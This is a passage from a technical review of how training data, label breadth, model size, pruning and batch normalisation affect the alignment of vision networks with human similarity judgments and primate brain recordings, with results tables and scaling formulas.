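| Zero-shot | ViT-B/32 | 37.45% | 44.74% | +7.3 |
| Zero-shot | ViT-B/16 | 38.31% | 44.62% | +6.3 |
| Probing | ViT-S/32 | 48.31% | 56.60% | +8.3 |
| Probing | ViT-B/16 | 50.48% | 56.49% | +6.0 |
| Probing | ViT-L/16 | 51.42% | 51.27% | −0.2 |

The zero-shot gains are about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the six ResNet-50 objectives compared earlier. Better classification doesn't explain these gains. The larger set raised ViT-S/32's ImageNet accuracy by less than one point (72.18% to 72.93%) but its probing accuracy by more than eight points. ViT-L/16's ImageNet accuracy rose by eight points (75.11% to 83.13%), while its probing accuracy stayed flat.

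ViT-L/16 is the largest of the four, but size alone is unlikely to limit what it gains from extra data, because a much larger transformer trained on billions of images reaches 61.18%. With only one network per image set, the exception could also be due to chance or to a difference in the training recipe.

The size of the other gains is also uncertain because the training recipe affects the scores. The softmax-trained transformer compared with NASNet-L earlier is also a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k, but with a different recipe. Its zero-shot score is 3.7 points higher than the score of the ViT-B/16 in the table, although its probing accuracy is lower, at 47.89%. Steiner and colleagues also found that the best augmentation and regularisation depend on the image set. Nearly every setting they tried helped on ImageNet-1k, but most hurt on ImageNet-21k unless training was long or the network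 was large. Two networks that each use a good recipe for their own image set may therefore differ in recipe as well as in images.

Even with ImageNet-21k, these transformers stay behind ordinary convolutional networks in zero-shot accuracy. Trained only on ImageNet-1k, VGG-16 scores 52.09%, ResNet-50 51.02% and the much older AlexNet 50.47%. This lead disappears after fitting, when ResNet-50 has a probing accuracy of 56.05% and ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21k has 56.49%. The extra data may mainly teach transformers what convolution already builds in, in which case convolutional networks would gain less from it. Muttenthaler and colleagues included no convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-21k. The survey included several, among them EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt models with matching ImageNet-1k versions, and comparing those pairs would help to test this idea.

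### Number of images and length of training

Steiner and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-1k for 300 passes and on ImageNet-21k for either 30 or 300. Counting repeats, the networks trained for 30 passes on ImageNet-21k processed about 390 million images each, the same as those trained on ImageNet-1k, while those trained for 300 passes on ImageNet-21k processed about 3.9 billion.

The networks in the table were probably trained for 300 passes rather than 30. Muttenthaler and colleagues report an ImageNet accuracy of 83.77% for the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k, which is closer to Steiner and colleagues' figure for the 300-pass version (83.96%) than for the 30-pass version (80.42%). If the networks did have the longer training, the gains in human alignment combine the effects of a more varied image set and ten times as much training.

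The larger set still produced more useful representations when training length was equal. Steiner and colleagues adapted their networks to 19 new visual tasks, and networks trained for 30 passes through ImageNet-21k did significantly better than those trained for 300 passes through ImageNet-1k. None of these tasks involved human similarity judgments. Scoring the 30-pass networks on THINGS would show how much of the gain in alignment remains at equal training length. This would require no new training, because Steiner and colleagues released their models.

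The closest existing test used people's ratings of distorted photographs. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* reports that increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million had minimal impact on vision transformers' agreement with people when the total number of images processed stayed the same. Variety could still affect agreement with people about how similar objects are.

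In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) varied the number of training images while keeping the classes fixed. They trained more than 600 models, many on subsets with 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 images per class. They measured behavioural alignment by comparing the models' confusions between objects with those of primates on 240 images. Alignment rose with the number of training images, and adding data helped more than adding parameters. But most of the models made 100 passes through their training images, so models with more images also trained for longer.

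Gokce and Schrimpf also trained models on ImageNet-21k, which has 21,841 classes. The models' alignment was close to what the researchers predicted from the trend on smaller image sets, so the large number of classes had no apparent special benefit. The alignment score was based mainly on brain recordings, so this result may not hold for similarity judgments.

### Number and breadth of classes

A more recent experiment suggests that adding classes can even reduce a model's alignment with human representations. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) kept the images, architecture and training settings the same and changed only the labels.

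To make broad classes, Mehta and Bonner ran all the ImageNet-1k training images through a pretrained network, such as CLIP, and found the main directions along which its representations vary. They split the images at the median of the first direction to get two classes, then at the median of the second to get four, and so on, so that n splits give 2^n classes. With eight classes, each label carries three bits, compared with about ten for 1,000 equally common classes. They then trained new networks from random weights on these labels.

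Human alignment here is the Spearman correlation between a network's table of similarities and one derived from 4.7 million human choices in the THINGS dataset. An AlexNet-style network trained on eight broad classes clearly did better than the same network trained on the usual 1,000, and better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and the self-supervised DINOv3. Networks trained with broad labels on only 10,000 images, about 1% of the total, still beat the 1,000-class network trained on all the images. Broad labels also matched or beat the 1,000-class labels in ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16.

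The loss is a plausible explanation. With ordinary labels, placing cows nearer to sheep than to trucks does not lower the loss, whereas treating cows and sheep alike does lower it if they share a broad class.

Labels made with CLIP could pass on some of what CLIP learned from captions, so the effect might be a form of distillation. Mehta and Bonner tested this by making eight classes without a teacher network's representations, sorting the ImageNet classes by whether a thing is natural or artificial, fits in the hands, and belongs indoors or outdoors. The resulting network still matched human similarities better than the 1,000-class network, though not quite as well as the one with CLIP's labels. A teacher is therefore not essential, but the choice of classes matters. When the classes came from raw pixel values, which reflect properties such as brightness, the networks matched brain recordings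 poorly.

The measure favours broad distinctions because most pairs among the 1,854 objects come from different categories, such as an animal and a vehicle. Much of a network's score therefore comes from separating these categories. The eight-class network had the higher score for 82% of individual objects, but each object's score is also based on its similarity to all the others, including those in other categories. The network might do worse on a set limited to a single category, such as furniture or fruit, as five of the survey's six image sets are.

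If fewer classes can improve alignment, the gain from ImageNet-21k probably doesn't come from having more of them. It could come from the additional images, the longer training or the mix of broad and narrow labels. Networks trained by Ridnik and colleagues could be used to test whether the broad labels help. They trained some networks with the original single labels and others on the same ImageNet-21k images with a separate softmax for each of the 11 levels, which trains a network to label a swan as a bird and an animal too. If the broad labels explain the gain, the second kind of network should match people better.

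### Image sets closer to human experience

People learn to see from a different mix of objects than ImageNet's dog breeds and household goods. In *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021) built EcoSet to reflect the categories that matter to people. It has 1.5 million images in 565 classes, which the researchers chose using word frequencies and ratings of how concrete the words are. The classes have everyday names, such as "dog" instead of "beagle". They found that networks trained on EcoSet were better models of higher-level human visual cortex than networks trained on ImageNet.

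Training on EcoSet did not bring the same advantage on similarity judgments. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' results, AlexNet has a probing accuracy of 51.30% when trained on EcoSet and 53.84% when trained on ImageNet-1k. ResNet-50 reaches 50.63% with EcoSet, compared with 53.72% for the public ImageNet version and 56.05% for the version that Kornblith and colleagues retrained. The two ImageNet versions were trained on the same images with different recipes, so the training recipe may explain part of EcoSet's deficit. Still, these results do not support the hope that more natural categories would make a network's similarities more human-like.

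The two findings are compatible, because one concerns brain recordings and the other people's choices. The choice of image set may also make little difference. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* describes EcoSet's advantage on brain data in earlier work as slight. In its own comparison, which included objects shaped like animals, the similarity tables of an AlexNet trained on EcoSet and one trained on ImageNet were strikingly alike.

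EcoSet's 565 everyday categories are broad but still far narrower than the eight classes, so the two results need not conflict. Training on EcoSet does not reward a network for representing dogs as more similar to cows than to trucks.

Other studies vary the kind of image more, but do not use human similarity judgments. Mahner compared four networks with the same architecture and objective, trained on faces, scenes, ImageNet-1k or OpenImages (a general collection of photographs). Networks trained on more varied images shared more dimensions with other vision models, but the differences were small and the image sets also differed in size. Comparisons with brain data give mixed results. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) reports the highest brain similarity for large DINOv3 models trained on many photographs from human-centric cameras.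 In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), networks pre-trained on richer image sets agreed less with monkey visual cortex than ImageNet-1k networks did.

### Billions of images and the apparent plateau

The largest classifier that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested was ViT-G/14, a transformer trained on JFT-3B, a private set of about three billion images in some 30,000 classes. Its zero-shot accuracy was 53.94%, only about one point above the 52.82% of a ResNet-50 trained with cosine softmax on 1.3 million images. The gap in probing accuracy was much larger, with 61.18% for ViT-G/14 and 56.73% for the ResNet-50.

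Image/text models show the same pattern after fitting. Versions of CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, have probing accuracies of 59.92% to 61.07%. BASIC, trained on 6.6 billion images, reaches 61.24%. Architecture again makes little difference. CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 59.92% and its ViT-B/32 scores 60.54%.

The image/text models and ViT-G/14 did especially well on triplets where people were nearly unanimous. They made almost no errors on these, while networks trained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k picked the wrong image 10% to 30% of the time. They also represented sports-related and royal objects much better than the ImageNet models did, but were worse on a few concepts, such as outdoor objects.

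A sixteenfold increase in images, from CLIP to BASIC, added at most 1.3 points. The highest achievable score is about 67%, because people disagree with one another. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that larger image sets won't close the gap, and that training may need other kinds of supervision. They also point to VICE, a statistical model fitted directly to the human choices, which reaches 64%. But VICE's task is easier because it has already learned from choices about the same images, and it can't process new photographs.

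The evidence for a plateau is at most suggestive, because the models differ in architecture, size and objective as well as data, and all the scores depend on a linear map fitted to a limited set of objects. AligNet's best student reached only 62.54%, even though its training drew on human judgments. Part of the limit may therefore come from how well choices about some objects predict choices about others.

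Gokce and Schrimpf found no plateau in recognition behaviour. Their fitted curve for behavioural alignment is

S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

where S is the score, with 1 as the maximum, and C is the computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations. The score keeps rising towards 1, but very slowly. Halving the remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000 times as much computation.

Growth this slow is easy to mistake for a plateau. If the same exponent related the number of images to the gap below the THINGS noise ceiling, going from 400 million to 6.6 billion images would shrink the gap by about 15%. From a starting score of 59.92%, that is a gain of 1.1 points, close to the 1.3 observed. On the same assumption, getting from BASIC's 61.24% to 64% would take roughly 30,000 times as many images. Whether the curve is flat or just extremely shallow, collecting more images of the same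 kind is not a practical way to reach the noise ceiling.

### Predicting how people learn

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues), the study of 86 models mentioned earlier, tested whether training on larger image sets also helps models predict how people use their knowledge of objects. In one task, 91 people decided which of two dinosaurs would like each of 120 objects as a gift, and learned the dinosaurs' tastes from feedback. In the other, 82 people repeatedly chose between two images to earn points. The correct answers depended on one property, either how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related an object was. Every trial used new images, so people had to generalise rather than remember the answers.

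For each trial, Demircan and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to a network's representations of the images from earlier trials and used it to predict the answer for the new image. They then measured how well these predictions accounted for people's actual choices, including the wrong ones, with

R² = 1 − L_model / L_random

where L is the negative log-likelihood of the choices. A value of zero means that the network predicts people no better than guessing.

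Networks trained on more images predicted people better, with a correlation of 0.52 between training set size and prediction accuracy. CLIP models took the top seven places in the gift task and the top six in the points task. But they also had the largest training sets, from 400 million to two billion images, so the ranking can't show whether they did better because of the captions or the number of images.

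To separate the effect of image/text training from that of the number of images, Demircan and colleagues compared networks that other researchers had trained on the same collection of captioned photographs, YFCC15M. Some learned to match images with captions, as CLIP does. Others used SimCLR's contrastive loss on the images alone, and a third group combined the two losses. At every model size, networks trained with CLIP's loss predicted people's responses better than those trained with SimCLR's, and networks trained with both did best. Image/text training therefore has an advantage that the number of images doesn't explain. The training data still differed, however, because captions contain information about a photograph that the altered copies used by SimCLR don't.

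Both tasks took their rules from dimensions derived from THINGS odd-one-out choices, so some agreement with the THINGS results is built in. Across models, the correlation with THINGS scores was 0.54 for zero-shot accuracy and 0.61 for probing accuracy, but the correlation with the ratings of animals, fruits and vegetables in the survey's human data was only 0.35. A larger image set may therefore help a model predict how people learn about objects without improving its match to the survey's judgments as much.

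## Depth, model size and pruning

In the 491-model survey, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that the effect of size depended on the family of networks. Alignment with people's similarity ratings improved with depth in ResNets and with size in Swin Transformers, but not with depth in ResNet-RS, an updated version of ResNet with newer training methods. Muttenthaler and colleagues, who used odd-one-out choices, found no relationship between a network's number of weights and its alignment.

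Extra layers let a network combine features in more steps, and extra width gives it more features to combine at each step. Both usually make a classifier more accurate, but higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that the similarities it represents between images will be more human-like.

### A change of recipe in the deeper ResNets

One series of networks in Muttenthaler and colleagues' results seems to show that depth does harm. The table compares ResNets from PyTorch's public library with the ones that Kornblith, Shlens and Le retrained with the same settings:

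| Layers | ImageNet accuracy, library version | Probing accuracy, library version | Probing accuracy, retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 69.76% | 54.97% | – |
| 34 | 73.31% | 55.30% | – |
| 50 | 80.86% | 53.72% | 56.05% |
| 101 | 81.89% | 52.06% | 55.95% |
| 152 | 82.28% | 50.74% | 56.04% |

The library versions lose more than four points between 18 and 152 layers, but they weren't all trained with the same recipe. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists two sets of weights for ResNet-50, the original with an ImageNet accuracy of 76.13% and a newer set with 80.86%. The accuracies in the table match the newer weights for the three deepest networks. For 18 and 34 layers, they match the original weights, the only ones PyTorch offers.

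PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes many differences between the two recipes. The original recipe trained ResNet-50 for 90 passes through ImageNet-1k, with random crops and mirroring as the only augmentation. The newer recipe trained it for 600 passes. It also erased random patches of images, blended pairs of images and their labels (mixup), pasted pieces of one image into another (cutmix) and used label smoothing.

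Label smoothing is the most likely cause of the lower alignment, since it reduced zero-shot accuracy by about five points in the comparison of ResNet-50 objectives. Mixup alone did not have this effect, and a ResNet-50 trained with it has a probing accuracy of 56.29%, compared with 55.97% for the same network trained with ordinary softmax.

The change of recipe can't explain the whole decline, however. The networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers were all trained with the newer recipe, and their probing accuracy still falls by three points. The retrained versions of these networks differ by at most 0.1 points. Greater depth therefore seems to reduce probing accuracy with the newer recipe but not with the one used for retraining.

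One possible reason is that PyTorch's developers tuned the newer recipe on ResNet-50. They note that its small training crops, 176 pixels wide, reduce deeper networks' ImageNet accuracy, but by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Deeper networks might also fit the smoothed labels more closely and so lose more information about which classes are alike. Training networks of all three depths with and without label smoothing would test this.

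### Series of networks trained alike

Other series in Muttenthaler and colleagues' results give a cleaner test, because size changes while the training stays largely the same:

| Series | What increases | Probing accuracy, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 101 and 152, retrained | Depth | 56.05%, 55.95%, 56.04% |
| DenseNet-121, 169 and 201, retrained | Depth | 55.18%, 55.36%, 55.37% |
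| VGG-11, 13, 16 and 19 | Depth | 55.91%, 55.84%, 55.86%, 55.86% |
| MobileNet-V2 at 1 and 1.4 times the standard width, retrained | Width | 55.17%, 55.11% |

No series varies by more than 0.2 points. The number of weights more than doubles in the ResNet series (from 25.6 to 60.2 million) and the DenseNet series (from 8 to 20 million). It rises by only 8% in the VGG series, because most of a VGG network's weights are in the large layers just before the class scores. The VGG series therefore varies depth while keeping the number of weights nearly constant, and depth has no visible effect there.

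EfficientNets grow in depth, width and image size together. Their probing accuracy is 50.82% for B0, the smallest, and 52.41% for B7, which has more than 12 times as many weights. Probing accuracy doesn't rise steadily with size, and B2 has the lowest, at 49.33%. Training recipes may also differ within this series, since the accuracy reported for B1 matches a newer set of PyTorch weights and the others match the original ones.

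Larger vision transformers did worse before fitting. Among those that Steiner and colleagues trained on ImageNet-1k, zero-shot accuracy fell by 2.8 points from Small to Base with 32-pixel patches and by 1.3 points from Base to Large with 16-pixel patches. Accuracy also fell from Small to Base among the networks trained on ImageNet-21k.

Size seems to help CLIP's ResNets, at least after fitting. Probing accuracy rises at every step from the smallest of five networks to the largest (59.92%, 60.22%, 60.38%, 60.86% and 61.07%). If size had no effect, the five results would fall in ascending order by chance only once in 120 times. The total gain is only 1.15 points, although the largest network uses roughly 64 times as much computation per image as the smallest. The larger networks also take larger images, so the gain may not come from depth and width alone.

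This advantage may exist only after fitting. Image/text models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower zero-shot accuracy, and CLIP's larger ResNets have higher ImageNet accuracy than its smaller ones.

### What changes with size in the survey's families

The survey's ResNet result could also come from a mixture of training recipes. Its model list contains several series of ResNets from different sources, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths don't say which of them showed the improvement with depth. Two of these series could help to check this. The `tv_` series has networks with 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers from PyTorch's library, and the `gluon_` series has five networks with 18 to 152 layers from another library. If alignment rises with depth within each series, a mixture of sources can't be the explanation.

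Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) introduced ResNet-RS in *Revisiting ResNets*. They concluded that training and scaling methods may matter more than changes to the architecture. They recommended adding depth where a network might overfit and increasing image size more slowly than EfficientNet does. A deeper ResNet-RS may therefore also process larger images, so a benefit from one could offset some harm from the other.

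The Swin comparison confounds model size with pre-training data. The configuration file of Towhee, a software library, uses the same model names as the survey. For both versions of Swin-Base, it links to weights released by Liu and colleagues whose file names contain "22kto1k", which indicates pre-training on ImageNet-21k (also called ImageNet-22k) before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k.

If the Tiny and Small versions learned only from ImageNet-1k, part of the apparent benefit of size could come from the larger image set, which raised alignment in most of the matched vision transformers. Comparing Tiny with Small and Base with Large would separate the effect of model size from that of training data, provided that the models in each pair used the same image set and image resolution. Resolution matters here because the survey includes Base and Large versions for both 224-pixel and 384-pixel images.

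Training differences may not fully explain the disagreement with Muttenthaler and colleagues. Depth, like architecture, could matter more for the survey's comparisons within a category than for choices among unrelated objects.

### Six hundred networks trained for comparison

Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own networks so that they would know the training recipes. They used ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, three EfficientNets, four sizes each of ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, AlexNet, and CORnet-S, a recurrent network that passes its activations through the same layers several times.

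Gokce and Schrimpf also built 33 variants of ResNet-18, changing only the width in 22 and only the depth in 11. The widths ranged from one-sixteenth to four times the original. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its input maps times its output maps, so it grows with the square of the width. The widest variant therefore has roughly 4,000 times as many weights as the narrowest. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted their curves to the total number of weights, so their results don't show whether it is better to add weights by increasing width or depth.

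Each network got five scores. Four measure neural alignment with monkeys, using recordings from areas of the visual system that run from early to late processing:

| Area | Images shown | Recording sites |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (primary visual cortex) | 315 textures | 102 neurons |
| V2 | 315 textures | 103 neurons |
| V4 | 2,560 images | 88 electrodes |
| IT (inferior temporal cortex) | 2,560 images | 168 electrodes |

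For each area, the researchers fitted a linear regression from one of the network's layers to the recordings, using 90% of the images. They then correlated its predictions for the other 10% with the actual responses, and repeated this ten times. The fifth score, behavioural alignment, measures how closely a network's confusions match those of primates. To get the network's confusions, the researchers trained a simple classifier to name objects from its activations on 2,160 labelled images. They divided every score by the highest value possible on that test, so 1 is a perfect score.

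### The two scaling curves

Behavioural alignment kept improving with more training computation, while neural alignment levelled off. The behavioural curve given earlier and its neural counterpart are

S_behaviour = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

S_neural = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

where C is again the training computation in units of 10^13 operations. The first number in each formula is the score that the curve approaches as computation grows without limit. The second sets how far below that limit a small network starts, and the exponent sets how quickly the gap closes.

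Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the remaining behavioural gap by 10^(−0.06), or about 0.87, which reduces it by about 13%. For neural alignment, the factor is 10^(−0.16), or about 0.69, so each tenfold increase removes about 31% of the remaining distance to the limit of 0.48. The neural gap shrinks faster, but the limit is less than half the highest possible score.

The curves give these values:

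| Training operations | Behavioural alignment | Neural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10^18 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 10^20 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 10^22 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

A ResNet-18 takes roughly 10^18 operations to make 100 passes through ImageNet-1k. Increasing computation 100-fold from that level adds 0.17 to behavioural alignment but only about 0.05 to neural alignment.

The benefit was smallest in V1, grew through V2, V4 and IT, and was largest for behaviour. This makes sense if early visual areas respond mainly to simple features such as edges, which even a small network can learn, while recognising objects takes more training.

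The rising behavioural curve is compatible with Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that model size made no difference to how well models matched human choices, because the two studies measured different kinds of behaviour. Gokce and Schrimpf compared recognition errors, and their behavioural score closely tracked a network's accuracy at naming images. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured odd-one-out accuracy, which was almost unrelated to ImageNet accuracy, with a correlation of 0.099 across their models. A larger network can therefore make more primate-like mistakes without judging the similarity of objects more as humans do.

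### Dividing computation between images and weights

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a larger network on fewer images or a smaller network on more. To find the best balance, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is 1 minus the average of the five scores, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training samples the network sees. E is the part of the shortfall that remains however large both become. The other two terms are the shortfalls from having too few weights and too few samples.

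Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so doubling the weights means halving the samples. The best balance is the point where a small shift in either direction no longer lowers L. Setting the derivative to zero gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The fitted exponents were about 0.3 for weights and 0.7 for samples, so a developer with ten times as much computation should use about twice as many weights (10^0.3) and five times as many samples (10^0.7). These exponents imply that α is more than twice β, so the shortfall from too few weights shrinks faster as the network grows than the shortfall from too few samples does as the dataset grows. After a modest increase in network size, the shortage of samples matters more.

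Gokce and Schrimpf also estimated a slightly lower limit on alignment from enlarging networks than from adding training images. When they enlarged the networks and used all the training images, the alignment score levelled off at about 0.44. When they increased the number of images instead, the estimated limit was 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet. Within the same family, larger networks needed many more images than smaller ones to reach the same score.

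This could explain why extra size helped CLIP's ResNets slightly but not the ones trained on ImageNet-1k. With 400 million captioned images, a large network has enough data to use its weights, but 1.3 million images may be too few. The explanation is tentative because four of the five scores behind the 0.3 and 0.7 exponents come from monkey brains, so the best balance between model size and data for matching human similarity judgments could be quite different.

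### The early lead of convolutional and recurrent networks

Architecture mattered most when networks had little training. ResNets and EfficientNets had fairly high neural alignment even with random weights, so small filters that slide over an image evidently produce some responses like those of visual cortex before any learning. But behavioural alignment started near zero in every architecture.

With few training images, the recurrent CORnet-S scored higher than the convolutional networks and the transformers. ConvNeXt and vision transformers started lower and needed more images before their scores began to rise. As training data increased, the architectures converged to similar scores.

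These results support the idea that a transformer can learn from extra data what is built into a convolutional network. The transformers' slow start could still be partly due to their training, because Gokce and Schrimpf used the original developers' recipes for ConvNeXt and vision transformers but a single simpler recipe for most of the other networks.

The training objective also affected how quickly alignment developed. A small vision transformer needed many more steps to reach a given alignment when trained on class labels than when trained with SimCLR or DINO. For ResNet-50, the choice among these three methods made little difference to how alignment developed.

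### How far the curves can be extended

Gokce and Schrimpf caution that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes and image sets they tested. Predictions from the behavioural curve are especially sensitive to rounding because its exponent is only 0.06. The unrounded value could be anything from 0.055 to 0.065, so halving the remaining behavioural gap would take between about 43,000 and 300,000 times as much computation.

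The limit of 1 is also uncertain, because the highest scores in the experiments were well below it and a curve that levels off at 0.9 could look much the same over the tested range. Behavioural alignment was still improving at the largest scales, but the results don't show that more computation will eventually make it perfect.

More evidence suggests that neural alignment levels off. Gokce and Schrimpf also saw this when they trained ResNets with SimCLR instead of class labels. They then tested 94 pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, and found the same pattern. Models with extensive pretraining had better behavioural alignment, but their neural alignment did not rise much above the plateau.

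Other brain data give mixed results. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compares models with 26 to 428 million weights. In its matched comparisons, the larger model never agreed better with brain recordings, and the larger of two DINOv2 models agreed less well. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that, across 594 vision models, alignment with the brain kept rising as ImageNet accuracy approached its maximum. That study relates alignment to accuracy rather than size, so better training could explain the trend.

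A plateau can also reflect the test. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) finds that, with linear prediction, the best vision models match a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity does, which leaves little room for a larger model to score higher. This probably isn't what limits the monkey scores, which plateau at 0.48, far below the highest possible value. The kind of data may matter too. *OmniMouse* (2026) contrasts Gokce and Schrimpf's plateau with earlier work that found none when predicting brain responses to language and sound.

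### Pruning

To prune a trained network, a developer estimates how much each weight or filter contributes, removes the least useful ones, and usually trains the rest a little longer to recover lost accuracy. Removing single weights leaves scattered zeros that ordinary hardware can't easily use to save computation, whereas removing a whole filter eliminates one of the layer's feature maps and the computation that produces and uses it.

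Hugging Face's *Model card for efficientnet_b3_pruned.in1k* describes one of the survey's pruned networks as "knapsack pruned from existing weights". The name refers to the problem of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. If filter f has value v_f and computational cost c_f, the task is to choose k_f, which is 1 for a filter that stays and 0 for one that goes, to maximise

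Σ v_f k_f, with Σ c_f k_f ≤ budget

Pruning filters based only on how much they help with classification can affect human alignment. Suppose a network represents a dog as (1, 0, 0, 1), a wolf as (0, 1, 0, 1) and a car as (0, 0, 1, 0). The first three features each identify one class, and the two animals share the fourth. The dog and the wolf have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the car has a similarity of zero to both, so the car is the odd one out. Without the fourth feature, a classifier can still name all three correctly, but every pair has a similarity of zero, so there is no odd one out.

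The evidence that this happens in practice is weak and comes from the survey's five pairs of networks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths write only that pruning EfficientNets "seems to slightly decrease alignment", while their ability to learn from few examples stays about the same.

The pruning was also mild, at least by number of weights. It cut B3's weights by 19%, from 12.2 million to 9.9 million. It cut B2's by only 9%, from 9.1 million to 8.3 million, according to Hugging Face's *Model card for efficientnet_b2_pruned.in1k*. Computation fell more sharply in B3, from about 1.8 billion operations per image to 1 billion. A small drop in alignment after such changes is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer removed most of a network.

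The pairs may not isolate the effect of pruning either. Both model cards cite *Knapsack Pruning with Inner Distillation*, which suggests that the smaller network in each pair also learned from a teacher. If the teacher was the unpruned network, distillation could have preserved some of the original similarities and hidden part of the harm from pruning. The survey also includes several unpruned versions of B3 with different training, so a fair comparison has to use the version that the developers pruned.

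If pruning reduces alignment, fewer weights alone are unlikely to explain the decline, since unpruned EfficientNets show no steady relationship between size and alignment on THINGS. Comparing the pruned B3 with an unpruned B2, which has slightly fewer weights, would test this on the survey's own images. If all three models were trained the same way and the pruned B3 matched people less well than both B2 and the full B3, the removal of particular features would be a better explanation than the smaller size.

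## Batch normalisation

Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that VGG networks with batch normalisation matched people's similarity ratings less well than those without it, but learned slightly better from a few examples. If the effect extends beyond VGG networks, it would matter because many convolutional networks, including ResNets, use batch normalisation.

### The algorithm

As training changes the weights in early layers, the numbers that reach later layers drift in size. Batch normalisation holds the mean and spread of each feature steady. Suppose a feature has the values h_1 to h_B for the B images in a batch. The network first computes their mean and variance:

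μ = (1/B) Σ h_i

σ² = (1/B) Σ (h_i − μ)²

It then normalises each value and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

y_i = γ (h_i − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

The small constant c prevents division by zero. In a convolutional network, the sums also run over every position in a feature map. With 256 images in a batch, the mean and variance for each map in the first layer of ResNet-50 are each calculated from about 3.2 million numbers.

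During training, the output for an image therefore depends on which other images are in the batch. To avoid this at test time, the network keeps a running average of the means and variances as it trains:

μ_stored ← τ μ_stored + (1 − τ) μ

where τ sets how slowly the average changes. At test time, the stored values replace μ and σ².

Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance over all the features of a single image. Group normalisation divides the feature maps into groups and does the same within each group. Neither method depends on the batch, so they don't need stored averages. ConvNeXt and vision transformers use layer normalisation, while AlexNet, NFNets and the original VGG networks have none of these normalisation steps.

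In VGG, batch normalisation comes directly after each convolution. At test time μ, σ, γ and β are all constants, so a developer can merge them into the convolution's weights w and bias b:

w′ = γw / √(σ² + c)

b′ = γ(b − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

The result is a plain VGG network that computes the same numbers, so a plain VGG can represent everything that one with batch normalisation can. Any difference in their alignment comes from training arriving at different weights.

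### How centring changes similarity

Subtracting a mean can change which images count as alike. Two images with the representations (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, mostly because they share a large first number. Subtracting their mean, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

The odd one out can change too. A third image, (1, 2), has a similarity of 0.71 to the first image and 0.14 to the second. The first two images are the most similar pair, so the third is the odd one out. If the network subtracts a stored mean of (3, 0), the third image becomes (−2, 2). Its similarity to the first is still 0.71, but the first two now have a similarity of −1, so the second image becomes the odd one out.

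The learned shift can undo the centring, since a β of (3, 0) restores the original numbers. VGG also has no batch normalisation in the fully connected layers before its class scores, where researchers usually read out the representation. The example shows that centring could affect alignment, but it doesn't explain the VGG result.

Centring matters in real comparisons. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, compared small convolutional networks with brain recordings from three people who viewed 720 images. With raw features, an untrained network's correlation with the primary visual cortex was 0.030 higher than a trained network's. After each feature was centred and divided by its standard deviation, the untrained network's correlation was 0.011 lower. This standardisation was part of the analysis, not the networks, so it can affect any comparison in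 which features have different means.

### The VGG pairs

The survey's model list includes VGG with 13, 16 and 19 layers, each with and without batch normalisation. For 11 layers, it appears to include only the version with batch normalisation, so the finding may rest on three pairs instead of four. The chance of all three agreeing by luck is one in eight, compared with one in 16 for four pairs.

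Sucholutsky and Griffiths' theory could explain why batch normalisation improves VGG's few-shot learning while lowering its alignment. It predicts that models with medium alignment learn worst from few examples, so a model can improve from there by becoming either more or less aligned. A simpler explanation is that batch normalisation makes VGG a better classifier. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) reports that it raises VGG-16's ImageNet accuracy from 71.59% to 73.37%. Across the survey's models, ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.68 with how well they learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 from one example each.

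The THINGS odd-one-out results given earlier don't test the finding, because the VGG networks used there appear to be the versions without batch normalisation. Their ImageNet accuracies for 16 and 19 layers are identical to those that Benz and colleagues list for VGG without it. Scoring the batch-normalised versions on the same triplets would be an easy second test.

### Networks that use something else

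The high alignment of NFNets fits the idea that batch normalisation reduces alignment, but NFNets also differ from other convolutional networks in their layout, size and training. Leaving out batch normalisation isn't enough to produce high alignment. ConvNeXt came near the top of Marjieh and colleagues' ranking and BEiT did poorly, although both use layer normalisation instead. On THINGS, VGG-16 scored just above ResNet-50 and AlexNet just below it, although only ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation.

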